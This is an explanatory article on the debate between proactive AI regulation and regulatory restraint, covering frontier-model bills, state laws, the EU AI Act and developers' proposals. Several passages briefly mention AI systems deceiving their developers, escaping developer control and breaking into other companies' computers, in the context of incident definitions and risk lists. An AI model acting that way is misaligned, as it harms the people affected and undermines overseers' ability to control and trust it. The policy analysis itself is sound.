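# Proactive AI regulation, regulatory restraint and international cooperation on AI security

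## What the dispute is about

Proactive AI regulation means that a government adopts binding rules for artificial intelligence, or otherwise steers it, before anyone has proved the harms those measures address. Under regulatory restraint, a government relies on existing law and voluntary measures, and adds new rules only once harm is evident. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability that developers have reached. It is also international, because a model that one state leaves unregulated can do damage in another.

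### One decision and two answers

Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model and plans to release it next month. Its own staff have tested the model and are satisfied. The government has to decide whether the company must also let outsiders test the model and wait for their result before releasing it.

A supporter of proactive regulation would require the test because the company has a financial interest in a good result, and a later penalty cannot undo some possible failures, such as help with a biological weapon. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a US Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would create a compulsory testing programme inside the Department of Energy. It would cover every developer whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power. Developers could not release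 a model without complying, and violators would face steep daily fines.

Supporters of restraint would leave the test voluntary. In their view, nobody yet knows which tests predict real harm, so a compulsory test would delay useful products and provide little assurance. US federal policy at the end of 2026 is close to this position. Its main text on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release, but they don't have to. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's briefing *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims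 any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, takes a position in between. Its starting threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model (training compute). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers (gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years) would have to retain a licensed outside verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would assess the developer continuously, but would not approve each model before release. The company in the example could therefore go ahead next month if it published a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the day of release. If the verifier later found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to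 refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

### Rules before release and rules after harm

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before a product's release, and *ex post* if it applies after the product has done harm. Compulsory testing is an ex ante rule. The usual ex post rule is liability, which lets the injured party sue and gives the developer a reason to take care, since it may have to pay damages.

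Under regulatory restraint, the ordinary law of fraud, negligence and consumer protection still applies to AI, and the Federal Trade Commission has already used consumer-protection law against misleading claims about AI products. Not every ex post rule belongs to the restraint side, however. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, described in the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Liability would arise only after an injury, but Congress would be writing the rule before most of the injuries it covers. Some proposals combine ex ante and ex post rules. A Senate draft reported in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would impose a duty of care on AI firms and give the federal government power to stop the release of unsafe models.

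Restraint here concerns the rules governments make. It is separate from pacing, the usual word for deliberately slowing or pausing the development of frontier models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was asking for pacing when he called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. A company can slow its own work in a country with no AI law, and a government can require audits and incident reports without limiting the speed of development. President Donald Trump practises regulatory restraint and rejects pacing. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he has dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces".

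### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the disagreement goes back to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the central passage, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people can control a technology while it is young, but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints his shorter version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

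Many effects of a technology become known only after people use it at scale and rearrange their work around it. Over the same period, the technology becomes harder to control because firms, customers and whole industries acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. Supporters of restraint worry mainly about acting before the effects are known, while supporters of proactive regulation worry mainly about acting too late. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) observed that scholars of technology tend to cite Collingridge for the second worry, but his argument gives equal weight to both.

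Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes society can find quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because society then loses less if it has to abandon them. He also wanted to keep several technical options open, and to favour many small units over a few large ones even at some loss of efficiency. His signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI, which depends on very large data centres, shows at least some of these signs. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how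 they would prevail against more powerful interests.

The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than for others. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as two separate conditions that have varied in practice. Air pollution from cars was manageable because the chemistry was familiar even when the cars were new. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and made manufacturers clean them up afterwards. The risks of civilian nuclear power were hard to know because severe accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but conditions for controlling them were good because there were few facilities, technically competent operators, several layers of backup and wide agreement that the danger was real.

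Frontier AI fits neither case neatly. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description well. But only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, which makes them easier to supervise than millions of drivers. Regulating after the harm occurs, as happened with cars, counts as a success only if the harm is gradual and reversible. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether the worst AI harms would be of that kind.

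### Who has to prove what

When there is little evidence, the outcome often depends on who has to produce it. The precautionary principle and "permissionless innovation" are two default rules for that situation.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective preventive measures. This modest version allows a government to act under uncertainty and leaves open how much it should do. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology, who must first show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong version, taken literally, would block every course of action, because delay and prohibition also carry risks. For example, delaying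 a medicine by five years can lead to deaths that it would have prevented.

Permissionless innovation is the opposite default. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer, who popularized the phrase in policy debates with a 2014 book of that title, argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Under this approach, society deals with problems as they arise. It works best when mistakes are small, visible and fixable, and is least useful when a first mistake could be very large.

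Under the strong precautionary rule, a company with a model ready for release must keep it off the market until the company has shown that it is safe. Under permissionless innovation, the company may release the model unless the government can show that it is dangerous. If the available tests can't show either, the first rule blocks the release and the second allows it.

The proposed bills divide the burden of proof between developers and the government. The FRONTIER Act would make developers document their risks and open their records, which is precautionary in spirit. But if the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model, the developer could request an expedited hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in 2026 would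 place more of the burden on the government. CNA reported that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before a model could be stopped, and that the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

### Collective security

Both default rules concern what a single government does at home. When people discuss what several governments might do together, they often use the phrase "collective security", which has an older and stricter meaning in international relations.

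Classical collective security is an arrangement in which states treat a threat to one as a threat to all and answer it together. The victors of the First World War made the first large attempt at this when they founded the League of Nations in 1920. The United Nations Charter of 1945 went further than the League by empowering the Security Council to determine that a threat to peace exists and to order sanctions or authorise force, though any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision.

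The members of an alliance promise to defend one another against outsiders, as NATO's members do in Article 5 of their treaty. A collective security system includes potential aggressors, and all its members promise to oppose whichever of them breaks the peace. This is a more demanding commitment than an alliance, since a state may have to act against a friend. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued in 1948 that such a system can prevent war only if its members can gather far more strength than any aggressor, share a belief in the order they are defending, and put the common defence above their conflicting interests.

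In discussions of AI, the phrase is used more loosely for almost any joint protection against AI dangers that cross borders, including shared warnings about incidents, common testing standards and limits on the most dangerous systems. There may be no aggressor. The danger could come from a criminal group, a company's accident or a system that has escaped its developer's control, and the state where it began might be among the victims. The classical remedy of force against a guilty state does not suit such a case well. The looser sense keeps only the original commitment that each state treats a danger elsewhere as its own concern. Under the stricter definition, an agreement among friendly states that leaves out a rival AI power would be closer to an alliance.

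### US federal policy from 2023 to the end of 2026

Several of the leading frontier AI developers are based in the United States, where the federal government has tried both proactive regulation and regulatory restraint within a few years. Meanwhile, the European Union and some US states have passed their own binding AI laws.

In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to test their models internally and externally before release. No public authority can enforce such safety commitments as such. Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies to set standards and provided for the government to receive the results of safety tests on powerful models. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He replaced it with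 an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and in December 2025 he signed another against state AI laws.

The administration partly reversed course in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review of AI models before release. A commentary on Mondaq attributes the change to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final text cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

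In the same month, despite its restraint in making rules, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. Some developers have since asked for legislation. OpenAI endorsed compulsory outside reviews in September, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a post that month, quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. By the midterm elections, Congress had still passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

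Those elections, on 3 November 2026, gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they held at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is less certain how much voters wanted AI regulation. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since voters may care about an issue that does not change how they vote. Many of the local contests also concerned data centres, and votes in those contests are weak evidence of voters' views on model testing.

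Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thought Trump might sign it. However, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about eleven Republican senators and some thirty Republican representatives. The National Law Review therefore expects that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and considers legislative gridlock a real possibility.

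The new majority has begun to set out what it wants. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to broaden its incident reporting, but Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits of models before release.

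## The case for regulating early

Supporters of proactive regulation include economists, safety researchers, senators of both parties and, since the summer of 2026, the heads of three frontier developers. They agree on little besides the need to regulate early. They rely on four arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Costs that fall on other people

The oldest argument comes from the economics of pollution. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money but harms the people downstream. An AI release can likewise injure people who have no contract with the developer. If the developer will not have to compensate them fully, it will take less care than they would want.

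In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that the threat of a lawsuit fails to correct this when the injurer cannot afford the damages, or when the victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. Suppose a release would earn $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society loses overall. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 million and the release still looks profitable. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil applied similar reasoning to AI, proposing that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest injury that could easily have been a catastrophe.

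Competition makes the problem worse. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology advances faster than people's understanding of it. He runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies in that race. A developer that delays a model for more testing is the only one set back by the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. A binding rule delays all its competitors too, which is one reason a company might ask for a rule it would not adopt by itself.

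Shavell also argued that it favours liability when a firm knows more about its risks than the regulator does, because the firm is then better placed to choose the precautions. Frontier developers today know more about their risks than regulators do, so this argument supports compulsory disclosure more strongly than detailed instructions on how to build a model.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Rules that apply after harm depend on somebody being able to repair the damage or compensate the victims. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), warned of cases where this may be impossible, including an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. If such a case is plausible, a government that waits for proof may learn of the danger too late to act.

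In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) identifies four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It chose them because it considers them severe, "difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. A released pathogen, for instance, spreads without further effort by the attacker. Similarly, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, once someone has published or stolen them.

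The argument is weaker for some of these risks than for others. A hospital can often restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, although patients may die before it does. The evidence also varies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei considers the cyber risk proven, but says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. He is therefore asking for rules on those two risks before anyone has shown the harm.

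### Rules that become harder to add

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had a duty to do better on AI, before the risks became real. His concern matches the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is harder to control once it is widely used. A rule imposed before a model's release might delay one developer by a few weeks, but the same rule disrupts thousands of customers once businesses have built their products on the model.

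The case for early regulation also takes account of the first half of the dilemma. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and feared that a law written then would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. The company therefore supported only transparency laws, to let evidence accumulate. He now believes that the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but that early action is already at least a year behind the technology.

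### Regulators need practice

An agency cannot start testing frontier models as soon as Congress tells it to. It needs engineers who could earn far more in industry, secure computers, and tests with predictive value. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to build this capacity in phases at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. CAISI would first get permanent legal status, faster hiring and access to classified computing. Compulsory evaluations would begin only once it could carry them out.

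Europe's experience suggests that preparing to regulate AI is slow. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, points out in a critique of OpenAI's plan that most of what the regime needs does not exist yet, including measurement methods, definitions of thresholds and qualified assessors.

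One could accept all of this and still oppose binding rules, since Congress could fund CAISI and leave testing voluntary. The objection is that CAISI could then learn only from what developers choose to show it. Governments without prepared rules may also intervene anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed Washington into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over models from Anthropic and then over models from OpenAI.

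### Choosing which AI gets built

Some supporters want governments to influence how AI develops as well as limit its dangers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, made this case in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that a technology can develop in different directions. Machine learning can produce software that replaces a nurse's judgement, or software that lets a nurse do work that used to need a doctor. Companies choose between the two partly according to which is more profitable.

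Policy affects which technologies are profitable. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate above 25%, and software and equipment at around 5%. A firm can therefore gain by replacing a worker with a machine that does the job no better. Acemoglu and Johnson want to even out those taxes and spend public research money on tools that complement workers. They point to renewable energy, where subsidies, public research and regulation drew firms into solar and wind power, and costs then fell steeply. Acting early matters because engineers build on what already works, so a neglected line of research falls further behind each year.

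In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers took a similar position in a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now", which called on governments and industry to steer AI towards complementing people instead of replacing them. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, objects that the statement gives nobody a specific obligation. Acemoglu and Johnson's tax proposal is specific enough for a legislature to vote on, but it would affect employment far more than catastrophic risk.

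For catastrophic risk, the corresponding idea is to favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Roughly half of Anthropic's framework is a list of such investments. The list includes stockpiles of reusable respirators, surveillance that can detect an unknown pathogen, and enough staff at the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws, each within seven days. Many of these investments would be useful even if the forecasts about AI were wrong. Respirators, for example, also work in a natural pandemic. The line between attack and defence is less clear in software. A model that finds flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief, so somebody still has to decide who may use it.

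Governments can also steer AI development through purchasing, standards and public computing power. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. Hassabis wants tests to check that models reason in text people can read, which would discourage developers from building models that don't. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a public computing cloud, CalCompute, among the provisions of California's frontier law.

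### What developers would have to do

Supporters differ over how much to demand. Their proposals, and the laws that already exist, combine five instruments.

**Testing before release.** The EU AI Act leaves most of the testing to the developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. They must also keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to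 restrict, withdraw or recall it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but a Congress hostile to testing could defeat the scheme by cutting CAISI's budget.

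Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Under its law, SB 315, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits, a year after most of the law takes effect.

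The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and examines its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for its safety framework have real authority. The developer writes that framework, so it could pass by keeping weak promises. The developer may also redact the auditor's report to protect trade secrets or security. It then sends the redacted version to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy and a summary (DLA Piper, 2026). Even the regulator therefore does not automatically receive the full text.

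Under Anthropic's more demanding framework, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish its own view of the danger, including whether the redactions were justified. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. New York's final text, by contrast, left out the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

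**Incident reporting.** California's deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. In the EU, developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

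Anthropic proposes a 15-day deadline for the whole United States, which is longer than the deadlines in two of the three states. Its definition of an incident covers stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. It might not cover a model that broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone. After several such break-ins became public in 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that developers promptly notify the organizations affected.

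**Licensing.** Under a licence, a product stays off the market until an authority approves it. Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it and can ground the fleet later. An approved third party would test each AI model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse its release. Axios describes an agency that would have this power from its first day, but Anthropic's framework presents blocking as one of several options and allows lawmakers to begin with something lighter.

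Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that US brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market, which would in effect be a licensing requirement.

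Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models, but the company's blueprint now rejects government approval. In a July 2026 newspaper article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman himself called for a US-led international forum that would set AI standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow them.

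**Liability.** The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only the Attorney General can enforce Illinois's SB 315, so injured people cannot sue under it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the federal schemes they propose should not give developers blanket protection from lawsuits, so a company that had passed every test could still be held liable.

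### How the laws and proposals compare

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Power over a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
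| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations; audit above $500 million revenue | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic (aviation-style) | 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Options include bans on further releases and limits on models in use | Fines that rise with global revenue |
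| Hassabis (finance-style) | Scores on benchmarks, updated regularly | None at first; later a test for US market entry | Exclusion from the US market, once compulsory |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | "Most capable" models; threshold left open | None | "Enforceable consequences", unspecified |

California's law dates from September 2025. New York's took its final form in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. That office could tighten the requirements without a new statute. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

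The state penalties do little to answer the argument about harm to others. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined at most $1 million for a violation in California, and up to $600 million under the EU Act. The state laws are useful mainly for the information they produce, which helps regulators gain experience and gives courts evidence to examine after an accident. None of them would prevent a determined developer from releasing a model.

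The triggers also have different weaknesses. Training compute is easy to measure before a model exists but is only a rough guide to danger, and Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall. Benchmarks are closer to what the public cares about, but a developer learns a model's score only after training it and could try to keep the score just below the threshold.

Federal law could eventually replace the state rules. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, and OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal regime were at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's plan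 describes preemption in far more detail than the tests and institutions that the rest of the plan depends on. If Congress enacted preemption first, the country could lose the state laws before the federal replacement worked.

### The limits its supporters accept

Critics say that "irreversible harm" can justify any rule. In one sense every loss is irreversible, since nobody can recover lost time or a lost life. If the imagined catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh any cost. Cass Sunstein, whose objection to the strong precautionary principle appears above, addressed this problem in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He accepted a precautionary rule for grave and irreversible harms, but only if regulators also weigh how likely the harm is, what the precaution costs, and whether it creates irreversible losses of its own.

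The proposals of 2026 try to meet the objection by limiting what the regulator may do. Amodei would confine the power to block a model to the four named risks, with protection against political favouritism. One safeguard offered in Anthropic's framework would require the agency to identify a specific violation rather than act on its own opinion of a model's danger. Violations would include a missing evaluation, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards. Another would require the agency to go to court, and a provisional order would lapse if the judge did not uphold it. Hassabis and Lehane would both exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier.

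If supporters want early rules because some releases cannot be reversed, then to be consistent they should require at least as much testing before release for an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities as for a closed one. Published weights are the clearest case of a release that nobody can reverse. Hassabis would subject frontier models to the same tests whether their weights are open or closed. Lehane warns against frontier rules that become "open-weights policy by another name" and says that most open models do not compete at the frontier, but in the same article he expects open models to approach today's frontier.

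Supporters do not present these limits as permanent. Amodei says future systems may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and could need harsher measures, though he does not want to adopt them yet. Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. None of the three companies' proposals sets a probability below which a catastrophe would be too remote to act on. The draft bill that Anthropic later took to lawmakers comes closest, by requiring that the risk be foreseeable and imminent.

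## The case for regulatory restraint

Most people who argue for regulatory restraint accept that AI can do serious damage. They doubt that legislators know enough to prevent it with new rules, and they expect hasty rules to cause damage too. In the United States, two different groups support this position. Free-market institutes, such as Cato and the R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, want the government to rely mainly on existing law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University want the government to do a great deal, but to focus on defences against AI harms rather than controls over AI models.

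### Writing rules for something that keeps changing

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. One of their examples is the compute threshold. Each year more models exceed any fixed number of training operations, so a rule meant for a few exceptional models ends up covering ordinary ones.

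*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives a smaller example. Legislators in Utah and Washington State want companies that offer AI companions to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to software. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and many such state laws make little provision for finding out. People who see a reminder every hour may stop reading warnings altogether.

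Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about legal categories in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" covers both software that decides claims and software that only turns scanned forms into text. They also distrust estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Neither method is available for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government can justify restricting people's freedom with such estimates.

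Supporters of early regulation can answer that a legislature's ignorance is a poor reason to let developers, who know more, withhold what they know. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and they want transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection because these measures produce evidence whichever side turns out to be right.

### Laws that outlive their reasons

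Dickinson and Frazier argue that legislative mistakes are hard to correct because statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganise around a new law and some people come to make their living from compliance, so the law survives by inertia even if it works badly. This is Collingridge's second worry, applied to the rule instead of the technology. One of the paper's examples is a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric. Manufacturers followed it nationwide, using flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health was understood only later. Another is the environmental impact statement that US law requires for many projects. Each may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, although government auditors found little information on the costs and benefits of the process.

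AI laws have been easier to change so far. Colorado's legislators voted to delay their 2024 law on AI discrimination, and New York cut the maximum penalties in its frontier AI law. But both changes came before companies had to comply, so they are weak evidence of how easily a legislature could repeal an established law.

Dickinson and Frazier would accept statutes that expire unless lawmakers renew them, but they doubt politicians will write many, because voters reward visible action. They would rather leave most questions to the courts. Precedents, like statutes, can remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply, but a judge can adapt a precedent to new facts without waiting for a legislature.

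### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. A $2 million audit is negligible for a company with $20 billion in revenue but could put a start-up with $5 million out of business. Adam Thierer borrowed the phrase "paperwork favors the powerful" to describe this effect in his statement to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025).

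The Cato Institute also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Large companies may lobby for rules that they can easily afford to follow but their smaller rivals can't. The heads of three frontier developers now support legislation, which naturally raises this suspicion.

The frontier laws and proposals are meant to avoid this by reserving their heavier duties for very large companies, usually those with more than $500 million in revenue. Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model may still pay indirectly for that developer's compliance through higher prices. Cato also claims that thresholds based on computing power favour large companies over efficient newcomers. This is hard to reconcile with the laws as written, because a newcomer that trains its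 models efficiently stays below the threshold.

Regulatory capture after a law has passed is a more serious concern. An agency that depends on a handful of developers for technical knowledge, and loses its best staff to them, may come to share their views. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar, 2026) considers courts less exposed to capture than agencies or legislatures. Narayanan and Kapoor favor having several regulators, ideally competing with one another.

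Restraint doesn't remove corporate influence, though, because companies with no regulator to capture can still make important safety decisions themselves. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) describes how Anthropic decided alone that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release, and chose which companies would get it first to repair the flaws it had found.

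### The victims of delay

Cato argues that holding AI back would cause harm by slowing down self-driving cars, medical tools and defences against cyberattack. People who die because a treatment arrived a year late usually never learn that it could have saved them, so they don't complain or sue as people injured by an AI system can. Cato cites forecasts that AI will add between 1% and 15% to US output over a decade, but the width of that range shows how uncertain the forecasts are.

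Whether reviewing a model before release saves lives overall depends on how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year. Delaying its release for a 90-day review would then lead to about 250 deaths, and a 30-day review to about 80. Suppose also that there is one chance in 10,000 that the model would contribute to a disaster killing a million people, and that either review would be certain to prevent it. Either review would prevent 100 deaths on average, which is more than the 30-day delay would cause but fewer than the 90-day delay would. If the chance is one in 1,000, both reviews would save lives overall, and if it is one in 100,000, neither would. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate this kind of probability, which is as much of a problem for Cato as it is for supporters of review.

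The example also makes the case against review look stronger than it is. Hospitals can keep using their existing models while the government examines a new one, so during the review they miss only the new model's improvements over the old ones.

Thierer's main historical evidence is the internet. In his comments to a House committee, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he credits Congress and the Clinton administration with leaving the internet largely free of new regulation in the 1990s. By 2022 the digital economy accounted for $2.6 trillion of value added, about a tenth of US output. Light regulation coincided with rapid growth, but that doesn't show how much of the growth the policy caused.

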